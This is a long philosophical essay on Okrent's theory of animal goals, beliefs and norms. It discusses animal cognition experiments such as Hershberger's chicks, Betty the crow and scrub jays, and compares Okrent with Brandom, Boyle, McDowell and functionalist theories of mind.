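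Devaluation tests whether an animal's behavior depends on how much it currently values the outcome. To test whether the behavior depends on the relation between what the animal does and what it gets, an experimenter changes that relation, for instance by delivering the food only when the animal does *not* press the lever.

An animal could meet the desire criterion without meeting the belief criterion. In *Habits in Pavlovian learning* (2026), rats learned to prefer a flavour that had come with a sugary solution. Rats that had not been exposed to it too much drank less of that flavour after filling up on the solution, so their preference depended on the solution's current value to them. This only required them to connect one taste with another, without any belief about what their own actions would bring about.

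Heyes and Dickinson's best-known example of an animal that fails the belief criterion comes from Hershberger's *An approach through the looking-glass* (1986). He put 40 hungry chicks, a few days old, one at a time into a straight runway with a food cup they had already learned to eat from. A tracking device moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. The cup moved twice as far as the chick for half of the chicks, and half as far for the others.

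Suppose that the cup starts at a distance *d* from the chick and moves *k* times as far as the chick does. After the chick has walked a distance *x* towards it, the gap between them is

*d* + (*k* − 1)*x*.

If *k* is ½, the gap is *d* − *x*/2, so the chick reaches the cup by walking twice the usual distance. If *k* is 2, the gap is *d* + *x*, so every step towards the cup widens the gap. The chick can get the food only by walking away from the cup, which then follows it and catches up.

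For some chicks only the cup moved, while for others everything they could see moved with it. Each chick had a hundred trials over ten days, with a minute to reach the food in each trial. The table shows how often each group succeeded.

| What moved | Twice as far as the chick | Half as far as the chick |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cup | 35% | 99% |
| Everything the chick could see | 22% | 94% |

The chicks in the left-hand column mostly chased the cup away. Every chick whose cup moved twice as far did worse than every chick in the matching group whose cup moved half as far. When Hershberger turned the device off on the last day, all four groups reached the food on at least 96% of trials, so the first two groups had not been too weak or frightened to walk to a cup.

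If a chick approached the cup because it wanted food and believed that approaching would get it food, we would expect it to stop after dozens of failures. Since most of the chicks didn't stop, Heyes and Dickinson conclude that such a belief does not explain why the chicks approached the cup.

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks did reach the food on about 30% of trials, which might be enough to sustain the belief that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson replied with the case of a pigeon that learned that a light signalled food and began to peck at the light. The experimenters then arranged for pecking to cancel the food. The pigeon gradually stopped pecking, so food followed the light again, and the pigeon started pecking again. It went through this cycle twice in forty trials. Food that it got by *not* pecking led it to resume, so it can't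 have been acting on evidence that pecking worked.

This reply works well for the pigeon but is less convincing as an account of every chick. Chick No. 3, one of those whose whole surroundings moved, succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. It stretched its neck, looked at a piece of shiny tape above the cup instead of at the cup, and sidestepped until the tape was in front of it. If it lowered its head too soon, it chased the cup away like the others, but soon gave up and went back to sidestepping. Hershberger regards this as a fixed pattern of movements performed while ignoring the cup, but it could equally be a clumsy means to an end that the chick had discovered for itself.

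Hershberger was testing William Powers's theory that animals use negative feedback to bring about the perceptions they intend. On this theory, a chick chooses what to approach, and its legs automatically do whatever normally makes that thing look larger. Reversing the feedback makes the legs do the wrong thing, but the chick still intends to reach the food. Hershberger therefore concluded that approach is a way of carrying out an intention, whereas Heyes and Dickinson concluded from the same experiment that the chicks' approach isn't based on a belief about how to get food.

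These conclusions are compatible. On Okrent's account, a chick can chase the cup for the sake of food, but it isn't instrumentally rational about how to get the food, because it doesn't correct its mistake. We should still be careful about concluding that chicks have no beliefs. A person steering with reversed controls also goes the wrong way for a while, even though she knows what she wants and what the controls do. Heyes and Dickinson accept that an animal may fail because the experimenter has changed the wrong thing, and they describe their criteria as useful in practice rather than logically decisive.

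### Betty's hook

All of these tests begin with a response the animal has already learned or inherited. Okrent also cares about whether an animal can do something new when its usual methods fail. The most famous example is a captive New Caledonian crow called Betty. In 2002 Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik were testing whether she and a male, Abel, would choose a hooked or a straight piece of wire to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Abel took the hook away, and Betty bent the straight wire into a hook and pulled up the bucket.

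The experimenters then gave the birds only straight wire. In the ten trials they counted, Betty made a hook and got the food nine times, and Abel got it once with a straight piece. Betty usually tried the straight wire before bending it, which suggests she bent it because it hadn't worked.

Later observations made Betty's performance less surprising. In 2016 Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that wild-caught crows of her species bend the plant stems they make into tools, using techniques much like hers. Betty also came from the wild, so she may have applied an old routine to a new material. But in 2009 Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery reported that captive rooks, which aren't known to use tools in the wild, also bent wire into hooks to lift a bucket.

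Even if bending was part of Betty's repertoire, she still had to use it at the right time. We would learn more from a task in which a hook gets in the way. Weir and Kacelnik partly did this in 2006 by giving Betty metal strips that she had to bend for some tasks and unbend for others. She managed both, though with some mistakes. This is better evidence of flexibility than the original hooks, but it comes from only one bird.

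### Jays and stale worms

Scrub jays hide food and come back for it later. In 1998, Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson used this habit to study devaluation and memory together. Their jays preferred wax worms to peanuts, but had learned that worms go bad if left for several days. The birds hid one food in one side of a sand tray and, 120 hours later, hid the other food in the other side. Four hours after that, they could search the tray.

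The jays mostly searched where they had hidden the worms when the worms were four hours old, but mostly searched for peanuts when the worms were 124 hours old. Clayton and Dickinson had removed the food and replaced the sand, so the birds couldn't smell which side was better. Another group of jays, which had never found a stale worm, searched for worms in both cases.

A jay therefore had to combine what it had learned about worms with its memory of where it had hidden these ones and how long ago. In another experiment, published in 1999, Clayton and Dickinson let jays that had hidden two foods fill up on one of them, and the jays tended to search for the other. This closely resembles the test with the rats, except that the jays were looking for particular items they had hidden themselves. Okrent would need this sort of evidence to show that a lion has beliefs about a buffalo she can't see.

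It is less clear whether jays think back to the past or plan for the future. In 2021 Piero Amodio and colleagues tested Eurasian jays, a related species, in two experiments designed to distinguish planning from a simpler tendency to store more of a food where it had been scarce. The birds' choices fitted neither idea, and the birds seemed to spread their food evenly. In 2023 Johanni Brea, Clayton and Wulfram Gerstner showed that a computer model with hunger, memory and associative learning, but no ability to relive the past, could reproduce the results of 28 experiments on food-hiding birds.

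The associative learning model doesn't undermine the claim that the jays act for goals. Associative learning may be how a jay remembers where its worms are and how fresh they will be. Okrent doesn't require any particular mechanism for belief, so he can accept the model as an account of how jays come to have beliefs. But if the birds searched in the same places whatever the food was worth to them, he could not say that they act for goals.

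### One rat, several theories

A rat that passes every test presses less when the pellets lose their value and stops when pressing no longer affects whether they arrive. We would have good reason to say that such a rat wants pellets and believes that pressing produces them. But philosophers who accept this could still disagree about why its states are about pellets. One might explain this by the causes and effects of those states, another by what such states did for the rat's ancestors, and Okrent by the goal for which the rat presses.

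None of these accounts has to predict that the rat will behave differently. Allen (1995), in *Intentionality*, observes that he is just as likely to end his sentence with a full stop whether he has a normal history or came together by accident two seconds ago. A rat that came together by accident, like Swampman, would press the lever just as an ordinary rat does, so we couldn't refute Millikan's view of such duplicates by watching it.

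Psychological theories of action are easier to test against each other, but they leave the same question open. In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) distinguish states that represent what is probable from states that represent what is valuable. They doubt that theories on which animals only minimise the mismatch between expectation and reality can explain everything animals do. The distinction naturally explains why a rat stops pressing for pellets that have become disgusting to it, even though it still expects pressing to produce them. But it doesn't explain what makes that expectation one about pellets.

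Allen thinks scientists can use philosophical theories without first deciding which is right, because each suggests something different to look for. For instance, if having contentful states requires being able to tell when things are not as they seem, we should look for animals that distrust what they see. He describes male vervet monkeys that treated an infant less aggressively when they could see its mother watching through glass. When she was behind a one-way mirror, they behaved as if she weren't there, and she was more aggressive towards them afterwards if she had seen them mistreat the infant. After a few such experiences, males in a cage with the mirror spent more time inspecting it than interacting with the infant. Allen calls this evidence anecdotal, but if it holds up, the monkeys came closer than Hershberger's chicks to treating a mistake as a mistake.

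## Acting on principle, social roles and language

Philosophers who follow Immanuel Kant hold that an agent acts for a reason only if it acknowledges a rule and acts because of that rule. A rat can stop pressing a lever for pellets it has come to dislike, but it can't state or accept a rule, so on this view it never acts for a reason, however well it does in experiments.

In *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*, Okrent contrasts this Kantian model with an Aristotelian one, on which an agent has a reason to do whatever would help it reach a goal. Suppose that someone takes an umbrella because she wants to stay dry. On the Aristotelian model, her goal is enough to give her a reason. Kant was dissatisfied with this, as Okrent reads him, because she merely happens to want to stay dry. A genuine "ought" has to bind every agent, whatever she wants, so it must come from a principle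 that any agent could accept as a law. (This is a severe reading. Kant did count choosing the means to an end as a use of reason, although he denied that it had moral authority.)

Kant held that one should act only on maxims that could be universal laws. Hegel objected that this principle is too abstract to guide action, and later Kantians made it more concrete by appealing to the norms of actual communities. Okrent says that when his teenage daughter provokes him and he treats her lovingly anyway, he may do so because he accepts that parents ought to. The rule applies to him as a parent, whether or not he benefits from following it.

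### The argument against animal minds

Okrent reconstructs an argument from the work of Robert Brandom, whose *Making It Explicit* (1994) explains meaning by social practices. Slightly condensed, it runs:

1. An agent's intentional states are those that help to explain its actions rationally.
2. The role of a state in these explanations fixes its content.
3. Rational explanations apply only to agents that act because they acknowledge norms and draw conclusions from them.
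4. An agent can acknowledge a norm only if it can make the norm explicit to itself.
5. An agent can make a norm explicit only in language.
6. So agents without language are not practically rational.
7. So agents without language have no intentional states of their own.

Brandom still allows us to say that a lion wants a buffalo. But he thinks the people who explain her behaviour supply the reasons, so her desire depends on their desires in a way that theirs don't depend on anyone else's.

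Okrent finds essentially the same argument in Wilfrid Sellars, on whom Brandom draws heavily, and in Donald Davidson. In his best-known version, from "Thought and Talk" (1975), Davidson instead argued that a creature can't believe anything unless it understands that beliefs can be false, and that it can get this understanding only by interpreting what others say. The monkeys that inspected a one-way mirror are some evidence against this, if the anecdote is sound, since they seem to have learned without words that appearances could mislead them.

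Brandom writes that actions are performances for which it is appropriate to offer reasons, and that offering a reason is making an assertion. These claims don't imply that only creatures that can make assertions can act because, as Okrent points out, it can be appropriate to offer a reason even if nobody ever does. Something is pleasant if it would give pleasure to creatures like us, so honey would still be pleasant in a world with nobody to taste it. In the same way, Okrent's dog can have a reason to bring him a toy even if nobody is around to cite it.

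Okrent accepts the first two steps of the longer argument, so he has to attack what Brandom says about acknowledging norms.

### Rules that need interpreting

A child walking very fast past a "No running" sign at a swimming pool needs to know whether this counts as running. If she can act rationally only by acknowledging a rule, she needs another rule about what running is, and then another about how to apply that one. Ludwig Wittgenstein noticed that this never ends, because each new rule must also be interpreted. At some point people must apply a rule correctly without consulting another, so Okrent concludes that it must be possible to act for a reason without representing it.

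This seems right, but Brandom agrees with it. He uses the same regress to argue that norms are implicit in what people do before anyone states them. If an agent can acknowledge a norm in practice without being able to state it, step 4 of the argument as Okrent sets it out is false, and animals might acknowledge norms too. Brandom can still hold, as he does, that such practices don't give anyone beliefs until they include making assertions, but the regress doesn't support that view.

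We also need to know what makes a norm implicit in a practice. Bad parents are still subject to the norms of parenting, and some communities have ideals that hardly anyone lives up to, so it can't just be a matter of people behaving alike. Training is a better suggestion, since a teacher who knows a rule can train a pupil to follow it before the pupil can state it. But there was a time when nobody could state any rules, so there were no such teachers.

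Sellars and Brandom therefore appeal to assessment. Members of a group treat one another's performances as correct or incorrect, and the pattern of their responses establishes a norm even if none of them can put it into words. Okrent thinks something like this must be true of social norms, but he doesn't accept that all norms arise this way, since a lion's hunt can succeed or fail without anyone assessing it.

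### Why a reward requires a goal

Creatures that can't speak can still assess one another by reward and punishment. Brandom mentions a behaviourist definition, on which a reward is any response that makes a behaviour more likely and a punishment any response that makes it less likely. He neither adopts nor rejects this definition, and Okrent argues that it can't do what Brandom needs.

Suppose some villagers scold a girl whenever she eats with her left hand, but she enjoys the attention and does it more often. The villagers have treated eating with the left hand as incorrect and failed to change her habits. On the behaviourist definition, however, they have treated it as correct, because scolding that makes her do it more often counts as a reward. If whatever she ends up doing counts as what the group has taught her to do, she can't break its rules, and it must be possible to break a norm.

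A behaviourist could reply that we should look at what scolding does to most people. This explains the girl's case, but not that of a speeding fine that hardly deters anyone, because imposing the fine still means treating speeding as an offence.

Okrent holds instead that a creature is rewarded only if it gets what it wants or, for simpler organisms, what it needs. Those who reward it must also be acting in order to give it something of this kind. (Machine learning uses "reward" in a different, technical sense.) An attempt to punish can therefore fail, as the villagers' did because they were mistaken about what the girl wanted. Acting on principle depends on norms implicit in assessment, which depends on reward and punishment, which depend on the goals of both parties. Okrent concludes that nothing can act on principle unless it also acts for goals, although many things act for goals without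 acting on principle.

Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon reported in 1970 that parents tended to approve or disapprove of what young children said according to whether it was true, not whether it was grammatical. This is a problem for the view that rewards teach children grammar, and one might doubt on this basis that people learn language by reward at all. It is less of a problem for Okrent, since a child who learns that one way of asking gets her the juice and another doesn't is still learning because she wants juice.

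The more serious weakness is in what Okrent infers about animals. His wasps have goals but no beliefs or desires, and his account of reward allows for creatures that have only needs. A Kantian could therefore grant that our ancestors had goals before they had norms, and still hold that their beliefs and desires came with language. Okrent could reply that punishing someone requires abilities that a wasp lacks. The villagers must notice what the girl is doing, choose something she will dislike, and try something else when it doesn't work. He regards this kind of flexible correction of mistakes as the mark of beliefs and desires. This is a good reply about villagers, but an animal that snaps at whoever comes near its food may not show that flexibility.

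### Brandom's best answer

Brandom claims that beginners in language don't need goals. They only need to respond differently to performances depending on whether their fellows treat them as correct or incorrect, and even an iron bar responds differently to damp and dry air.

In *Games and Workshops* (2010), Okrent replies that damp air is a physical kind, whereas being treated as correct is not. People disapprove with a frown, a silence or a fine, and a laugh can express approval or contempt. He compares this with how his dog, Mac, distinguishes dominant from submissive individuals. A cocker spaniel down the block and a girl across the street are both submissive, but they have no physical feature in common that would explain why Mac treats them alike. They are alike in how they are likely to respond to him, which matters to Mac because he is trying to stay safe and comfortable.

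Brandom has two ways of answering this, one of which is to anchor norms in something physical. He imagines a community in which people must show a certain leaf before entering a hut. Anyone who enters without the leaf loses the right to attend a festival, and if she goes anyway, the others beat her with sticks. Losing the right is a normative sanction, but it seems we can describe the beating without mentioning norms. Okrent replies that a beating is only one of countless ways to object to a guest, and that at some religious festivals it can even express approval. Having the leaf is also not the same as having permission, since she may have stolen it.

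Brandom's other answer, seemingly his best, is that norms need no basis outside other norms and can go "all the way down". The penalty for breaking one norm may be the loss of a right, which changes what other people are permitted to do to the offender, and those permissions depend on further norms. On this reading, he never promised to reduce norms to anything else. We also treat what people say as correct or incorrect, so we understand the community's norms by taking part in a practice of the same kind. Okrent calls a version of this answer a bank draft that nobody has redeemed, but that is an objection only if Brandom has to provide a reduction.

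Other philosophers have had much the same dispute. Anandi Hattiangadi objected that Brandom's implicit norms don't escape the regress of rules and are nothing more than regular behaviour. Salis (2019), in *Implicit Norms*, replies that they do escape the regress and are more than regular behaviour, if we understand sanctions correctly and see normative language as expressing what is already implicit in practice. *Brandom on the sources of normativity*, by contrast, calls the first chapter of *Making It Explicit* one of the book's most unsatisfactory parts.

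Even if Brandom correctly explains what norms are, we still need to explain how a beginner learns which performances her fellows accept. Okrent thinks she must already be instrumentally rational, because the distinction isn't a physical one, but this doesn't follow. In 1995 Shigeru Watanabe and colleagues reported that pigeons trained to distinguish paintings by Monet from paintings by Picasso could also sort paintings they had never seen. There is no simple physical difference between the two painters' works, and the pigeons probably weren't reasoning about means and ends. But they learned because they were hungry and the right pecks brought them food. Their success suggests that a learner needs goals, but it doesn't show that a learner needs beliefs.

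### Chess and carpentry

Brandom calls the core of language "the game of giving and asking for reasons". Someone who asserts that the meat is fresh commits herself to other claims, such as that the animal wasn't killed last month, and she may have to show that she is entitled to her assertion. On his view, an assertion's meaning depends on these commitments and entitlements, much as being a bishop in chess depends on how players may move the piece.

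Okrent accepts most of this but thinks that a carpenter's workshop is a better comparison than a game. If all chess players agree that bishops move diagonally, they cannot be wrong about it. Carpenters also have customs that determine what a hammer is and how to use it, but they build things for use, and some customs are better than others for that purpose. A carpenter who breaks with custom and builds a better house has, in a sense, used her hammer well, even if every other carpenter disapproves.

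We likewise judge both whether an assertion is justified and whether it is true. A doctor in 1800 who blamed malaria on bad air had good grounds by his colleagues' standards, but what he said was false. For Okrent, the community's standards determine whether an assertion is justified, while its truth depends on what assertions are for. Adapting William James's description of truth, he says that an assertion's truth is a matter of "what is good in the way of assertion".

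The fact that speakers must have goals doesn't establish this. Okrent admits that only practically rational agents can play chess, and chess is still a game. Brandom can also explain, without appealing to a purpose outside the game, how everyone might be wrong. We distinguish what a speaker thinks she is committed to from what she is really committed to, and we can do this for anyone, including ourselves.

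Okrent's alternative also has to account for false beliefs that are useful. If villagers avoid a polluted pond because they think it is haunted, their belief keeps them healthy. He could say that the belief would fail in other situations, for instance if they performed an exorcism and then drank the water. This is a sensible reply, but it means that truth can't consist in an assertion's success on any one occasion.

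### Baboons, carpenters and a dead rhinoceros

*Nature and Normativity* explains how such standards could arise among animals. According to Garson, Okrent uses "should" for what an organism needs to do to survive, and "ought" for the norms of social roles, tools and language, which are less directly connected with survival. Okrent thinks baboons already respond to some norms of the second kind. For example, dominant and subordinate females have different roles, and baboons need to fill their roles well because they survive as a group.

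It is hard to tell whether a baboon is responding to an "ought" or merely being careful. A subordinate female who gives way at a fruit tree also avoids a bite. Thore Bergman and colleagues (2003) played wild baboons recorded calls arranged to sound as if a lower-ranking female had got the better of a higher-ranking one. The baboons looked towards the loudspeaker for longer when the calls suggested that the ranks of two families had been reversed. So baboons know a good deal about each other's ranks, but they may have been surprised without thinking that anyone had done wrong. If baboons with nothing to gain took sides against the upstart, that would be stronger evidence that they respond to an "ought".

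It is also unclear whose success counts, because a subordinate role may be good for the troop but bad for the female who fills it. If she ought to defer because the troop needs order, the norm no longer comes from her own need to stay alive. The same problem arose with the salmon that dies after spawning.

People have far more varied roles than baboons do. Garson reports that Okrent explains this by people's sensitivity to "two-dimensional" norms, which fix both an end and a method. A carpenter ought to make things out of wood, and to do so in the established way. If she discovers a better way to build houses, she can't fully satisfy both demands. The community then has to decide whether to condemn her or change its methods, which allows it to adapt to new conditions without waiting for evolution. Baboons don't face this kind of conflict. Neither does Mac, who according to *Games and Workshops*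 can't recognise a hammer as a hammer or a bishop as a bishop.

Okrent holds that we must understand roles before tools, since what a hammer is depends on other tools and ultimately on what carpenters do. This view owes something to Heidegger's similar treatment of tools. Garson is harsh about much of Okrent's book but thinks this suggestion could be fruitful for theories of artifacts and language.

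People sometimes act on principle to their own cost. According to the review of *Rational Animals* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Okrent accepts this and argues that it is instrumentally rational for highly social and adaptable creatures to regulate their actions by principles. That is a good reason to have principles in general, but it doesn't give a soldier a reason to stay at his post when he will die there. Okrent could reply that social life explains why there are norms for soldiers, while this soldier stays simply because soldiers ought to. That reply seems right, but it means that Kant's model describes the soldier's own reason better than Aristotle's does.

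Language, on this account, mainly helps people to change their roles and settle the conflicts that two-dimensional norms produce. In Okrent's example of a word at its simplest, as Garson describes it, someone shouts "rhino" because a dead rhinoceros is over the hill, and the others go to get it although they can't see it. Okrent treats the call as a tool. Its end is to correlate with the presence of rhinos, and the proper way to use it is to alert the group so that they act accordingly. Its truth condition is whatever must be the case for their action to succeed, here that a dead rhino is nearby.

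Taken literally, this has the same fault as the rule that gave the lion too many beliefs. The group will fail if hyenas have already stripped the rhino carcass, even though the call was true. If they find a dead buffalo instead of a rhino, they will eat well although the call was false. Okrent has to say that they set out to get a rhino, not just meat. This is easier if they have another call for buffalo and bring different tools when they hear it. If "rhino" is their only call, it may mean no more than "meat". So a call's meaning depends partly on which other calls the group could have used, as Brandom would expect.

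This helps with the search for Vulcan, which Okrent's formula for goals couldn't distinguish from a search for some other planet. Urbain Le Verrier argued in 1859 that matter orbiting closer to the sun could explain a small discrepancy in Mercury's motion. Astronomers who accepted that there was a planet there committed themselves to other claims, for instance that a dark spot would sometimes cross the sun's disc. They were looking for Vulcan because they were looking for whatever would bear out these claims. But the connections between the claims are mainly what make the search a search *for Vulcan*, and the astronomers' other goals explain why they cared about it.

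### Whether reason changes the animal underneath

A hiker and a deer both see a snake on the path. A layered view like Okrent's naturally suggests that both perceive the snake in the same sense, and that the hiker can also reflect on what she sees. Matthew Boyle, in "Additive Theories of Rationality" (2016), calls such views additive because they describe perception and desire without mentioning reason, then add reason as a separate capacity to monitor them. He prefers a transformative view, on which becoming rational changes what it is to perceive and to want. If he is right, we can't explain the hiker's perception by starting with the deer's.

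John McDowell had defended a similar position in *Mind and World* (1994). He argued that an experience can justify a belief only if the experience itself already involves concepts. If seeing the snake merely caused the hiker's belief, as a blow to the head might, it would excuse the belief without justifying it. McDowell accepts that animals perceive things, and in later work he accepts that a deer running from danger is responding to a reason to run. But he thinks the deer can't respond to it *as* a reason, because it can't consider whether the danger is reason enough.

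Boyle thinks additive views face two problems like those that troubled Descartes's separation of mind from body. The first is how reason interacts with perception and desire. If the hiker's fear is just what the deer feels, it seems to be a push that her reason can permit or resist, and it is hard to see how it could present her with a consideration in favour of running. The second is the unity of the person. If her reason oversees an animal that sees and fears, she ought to think of that animal as "it", but she thinks that *she* is afraid.

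Okrent has a better answer than most additive theorists. He holds that each goal depends on its place among the agent's other goals, so a creature that acquires principles and a language will not keep its old desires unchanged. Someone fasting for religious reasons doesn't want food in quite the way a hungry lion does. Okrent can accept this and still maintain that his rule for desires gives the content of both. He can also say that the hiker's fear always concerned something that mattered to her, and that language lets her say what that is and question it.

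This doesn't fully answer McDowell. Okrent's rule specifies when the hiker's perception is accurate, but the hiker also takes what she sees to justify what she believes. A deer's perceptions can be just as accurate without justifying anything to the deer.

Experiments are unlikely to settle the matter by themselves. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. An additive theorist will say that perception is working independently of reason, but McDowell can reply that the experience only presents the lines as unequal and that the viewer remains free to reject it. The Stroop effect seems to favour the other side. People are slow to name the colour of the ink when the word "red" appears in green, so learning to read has changed what happens when they look at marks on paper, which suggests that education changes some of our perception.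 But Boyle's claim is about all perception and what kind of state it is, and reaction times can't establish that.

Evidence from people who lose language has similar limits. Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal reported in 2000 that a man with severe aphasia, who could no longer use grammar, still passed tests of causal reasoning and of understanding what others believe. So an adult can reason in these ways without grammar. But the man had spoken normally for most of his life, and any effects language had on his mind might have remained after he lost the ability to speak.

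It would be more useful to argue about what the hiker's perception and the deer's have in common. Boyle needs to explain why both count as perception. Okrent answers that both guide behaviour towards a goal. Boyle could accept this but deny that it describes a shared ingredient, just as red and blue are both colours even though red isn't colour with something added.

To show a shared ingredient, Okrent would need to find a state that exists before reason develops and continues unchanged afterward. Infants are the best place to look. A ten-month-old reaches for a toy she has seen someone hide, and at three she can say that she wants it and why. If we can explain her reaching in the same way at both ages, language has added something to a desire she already had. If at three she wants the toy because it is *hers*, and gives it up when someone shows her that it isn't, the desire itself has changed.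 Most children probably have desires of both kinds for years, which would be hard to reconcile with Boyle's claim that reason changes them all. His view would still be compatible with Okrent's argument about reward, since a child must want something before anyone can reward her, even if her wants later become different in kind. But if Boyle is right, Okrent could not use the lion's wanting a buffalo to explain what it is for a person to want lunch.

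## How functionalism, teleosemantics and the intentional stance differ from Okrent's view

Brandom and Davidson deny that a lion wants a buffalo in the sense that a person wants lunch. Okrent's other main rivals mostly agree that it does, but disagree with him about what makes this true. Functionalists appeal to the causes and effects of a state inside the lion. Teleosemanticists appeal to what that state, or whatever uses it, is supposed to do. Daniel Dennett appeals to how well we can predict the lion by treating it as rational.

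### Defining a desire for coffee

Functionalists define a mental state by its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple definition of pain as the state that injury tends to cause and that tends to cause anxiety, wincing and the desire to be rid of it. It doesn't matter what the state is made of, so pain might be the activity of certain nerve fibres in human beings and a silicon state in a Martian.

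In the 1960s Hilary Putnam modelled the mind on a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite number of states. A table of instructions specifies everything such a machine does, and each instruction has the same form:

*If the machine is in state S₁ and receives input I, it goes into state S₂ and produces output O.*

Suppose that Blanca is in S₁, and someone offers her coffee. She says yes, drinks it and goes into S₂. If someone offers her coffee while she is in S₂, she says no and stays in S₂. The table distinguishes wanting coffee from not wanting it without using the word "want". (Putnam preferred a version in which the table gives only the probability of each new state and output, which is more realistic about Blanca.)

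But a state in a machine table is the state of the whole machine. Blanca can stop wanting coffee and go on believing that it is raining, so her desire can't be her total state. David Lewis avoided this problem in 1972 with a technique of Frank Ramsey's that defines several states at once. We begin with some things that everyone knows about wanting coffee:

1. A morning without coffee tends to cause a desire for coffee.
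2. The sight of a full pot tends to cause the belief that there is coffee in it.
3. This desire and this belief together tend to cause pouring and drinking, unless there is also a strong desire to avoid coffee.
4. Drinking coffee tends to end the desire for it.

We then join these sentences together and put a variable in place of each mental state:

*There are states x, y and z such that a morning without coffee tends to cause x; the sight of a full pot tends to cause y; x and y together tend to cause pouring and drinking, unless z is present; and drinking coffee tends to end x.*

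Blanca wants coffee if and only if she has states that are related in this way and is now in the one that has the role of *x*. The definition mentions coffee only when it describes her surroundings and what she does. A serious version would need many more generalisations, because her beliefs about money, sleep and the café on the corner also affect what she does about coffee.

### Movements and acts

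In *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*, Okrent says that most functionalists start from the wrong description of behaviour. They use mental states to explain behaviour described without goals, whereas reasons explain what agents do under descriptions that already mention a goal. For example, we say that Blanca the lion conceals herself because she is hunting and sees that the buffalo is upwind, but we don't normally cite her reasons to explain why her left foreleg bent by forty degrees.

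A functionalist could reasonably answer that a science of the mind should explain the bending leg too, but it is hard to say what a desire does without mentioning goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Blanca wants coffee if she is disposed to order it when someone offers it and has no stronger desire to avoid it. But people order things to get them. Blanca might say "yes, please", nod, point at a menu or hold out her cup, and these movements have little in common except that each is a way of getting coffee. The same article first describes desires as states with certain causal relations to a system's goals and needs. If functionalists need goals to define desires, they can't also explain all goals by desires.

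They could instead group movements by their results. In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker proposed that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On his account, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it were true. Nodding and pointing then belong together because both tend to bring Blanca coffee. Stalnaker's proposal is very close to Okrent's rules for the content of beliefs and desires, but he refers only to tendencies.

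The difficulty is that Blanca's ordering coffee also tends to enrich the café's owner, as eating cheese tends to make a mouse defecate. Stalnaker can appeal to further dispositions, since Blanca would presumably take the coffee if it were free. Okrent has the same problem and tries to solve it by considering what sort of life the agent leads. Stalnaker's approach seems more useful for understanding Blanca, because people's lives vary so much, while Okrent's is more useful for understanding a lion we have seen only once.

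### What a system will do and what it should do

A causal role specifies what a system will do, or will probably do, in given circumstances, but not what it should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* makes the related point that if a trait's causal role consists of what the trait is actually disposed to do, a trait that lacks the disposition also lacks the role. A pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin would then not be malfunctioning, because secreting melatonin would no longer be part of its role.

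Saul Kripke raised this difficulty about meaning in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a boy always forgets to carry when he adds, so he is disposed to say that 68 and 57 make 115. If his dispositions alone determine what he means by "plus", he is correctly performing some other operation, for which 115 is the right answer, rather than adding badly.

Functionalists reply that reliable dispositions supply the standard once we idealise them. The boy would say 125 if he were less hurried and paid more attention, and his mistake is the difference between that answer and the one he gives. Physicists also idealise when they calculate how a ball would roll without friction, and nobody thinks their calculation depends on values.

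But a physicist can describe friction without saying that it makes balls roll *wrongly*. To idealise the boy, we have to decide which of his dispositions to set aside, and if we set aside the ones that lead to wrong answers, we are already using the standard we hoped to explain. We can describe hurry and inattention without that standard, but a boy may forget to carry even when he is calm and attentive.

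Functionalists might say that the thinker must also be in good working order. Jerry Fodor's theory of content, which he offered as an alternative to teleosemantics, relies on an "intact" perceiver and thinker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this seems to require a notion of proper functioning, which teleosemanticists have been trying to supply.

Lewis proposed a different solution in "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980). He imagined a madman whose pain comes from moderate exercise on an empty stomach, makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and doesn't bother him at all. Lewis counted this as pain because the madman is in the state that typically plays the role of pain in his population, such as his species. So a functionalist can say that something has gone wrong with the madman, or at least that he is unusual.

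This brings Lewis close to Okrent, whose formula for goals also refers to what agents of a certain type typically do. But they disagree about why the typical case matters. Lewis's standard would change if most human beings went mad in the same way. Okrent would not conclude that lions are supposed to stop eating just because most of them had, since those lions would be dying.

### Building biological function into the causal role

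William Lycan and Elliott Sober proposed in the 1980s that functionalists should use "function" in the biologist's sense. On this view, often called teleofunctionalism, a state is a desire for coffee if it is *supposed* to lead to getting coffee, even if it doesn't.

Lycan wanted to avoid attributing minds to things that have none. Ned Block had objected that the states of Bolivia's economy might happen to be related to one another as the states of a mind are. Lycan also discusses Ian Hinckfuss's example of a pail of water in the sun. The pail contains so much molecular activity that its molecules' movements might briefly match the pattern of activity in a human brain. If any matching pattern were enough for a mind, the pail would then have one. Lycan can deny this because nothing in the pail has the function of keeping an organism informed or getting it what it needs.

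According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is less of a change than it may seem, because earlier functionalists often spoke of the "normal" or "characteristic" role of a mental state. But it does answer the objection that functionalists can tell us only what a system will do.

Okrent still disagrees with teleofunctionalists about the order of explanation. They hold that Blanca reaches for the pot in order to get coffee because the state that moves her arm has the function of getting coffee. Okrent holds that the reaching has its goal because of its place in her life, and that the state is a desire for coffee because it helps to explain why she has that goal now.

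Okrent's argument that digger wasps have goals without desires doesn't rule out teleofunctionalism. A teleofunctionalist can accept it and add that some simpler mechanism in the wasp has the function of getting the cricket into the burrow. Goals would then depend on the functions of inner mechanisms, though not always on mental states.

The difference may matter more when a desire is new. Evolution did not favour a desire for coffee in particular, still less a desire to find Vulcan. Ruth Millikan handles such cases by deriving new functions from old ones. A chameleon's colouring mechanism has the function of matching the animal's skin to whatever it is sitting on, so when it sits on a pattern that no chameleon has met before, the matching pattern in its skin has a function too. Similarly, a general mechanism for forming desires could give each new desire a function. Okrent says that a one-off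 goal makes sense as a contribution to the typical goals of the agent's kind. Millikan is more precise because she explains how a particular new function comes from an old one, although someone still has to describe the mechanism for desires.

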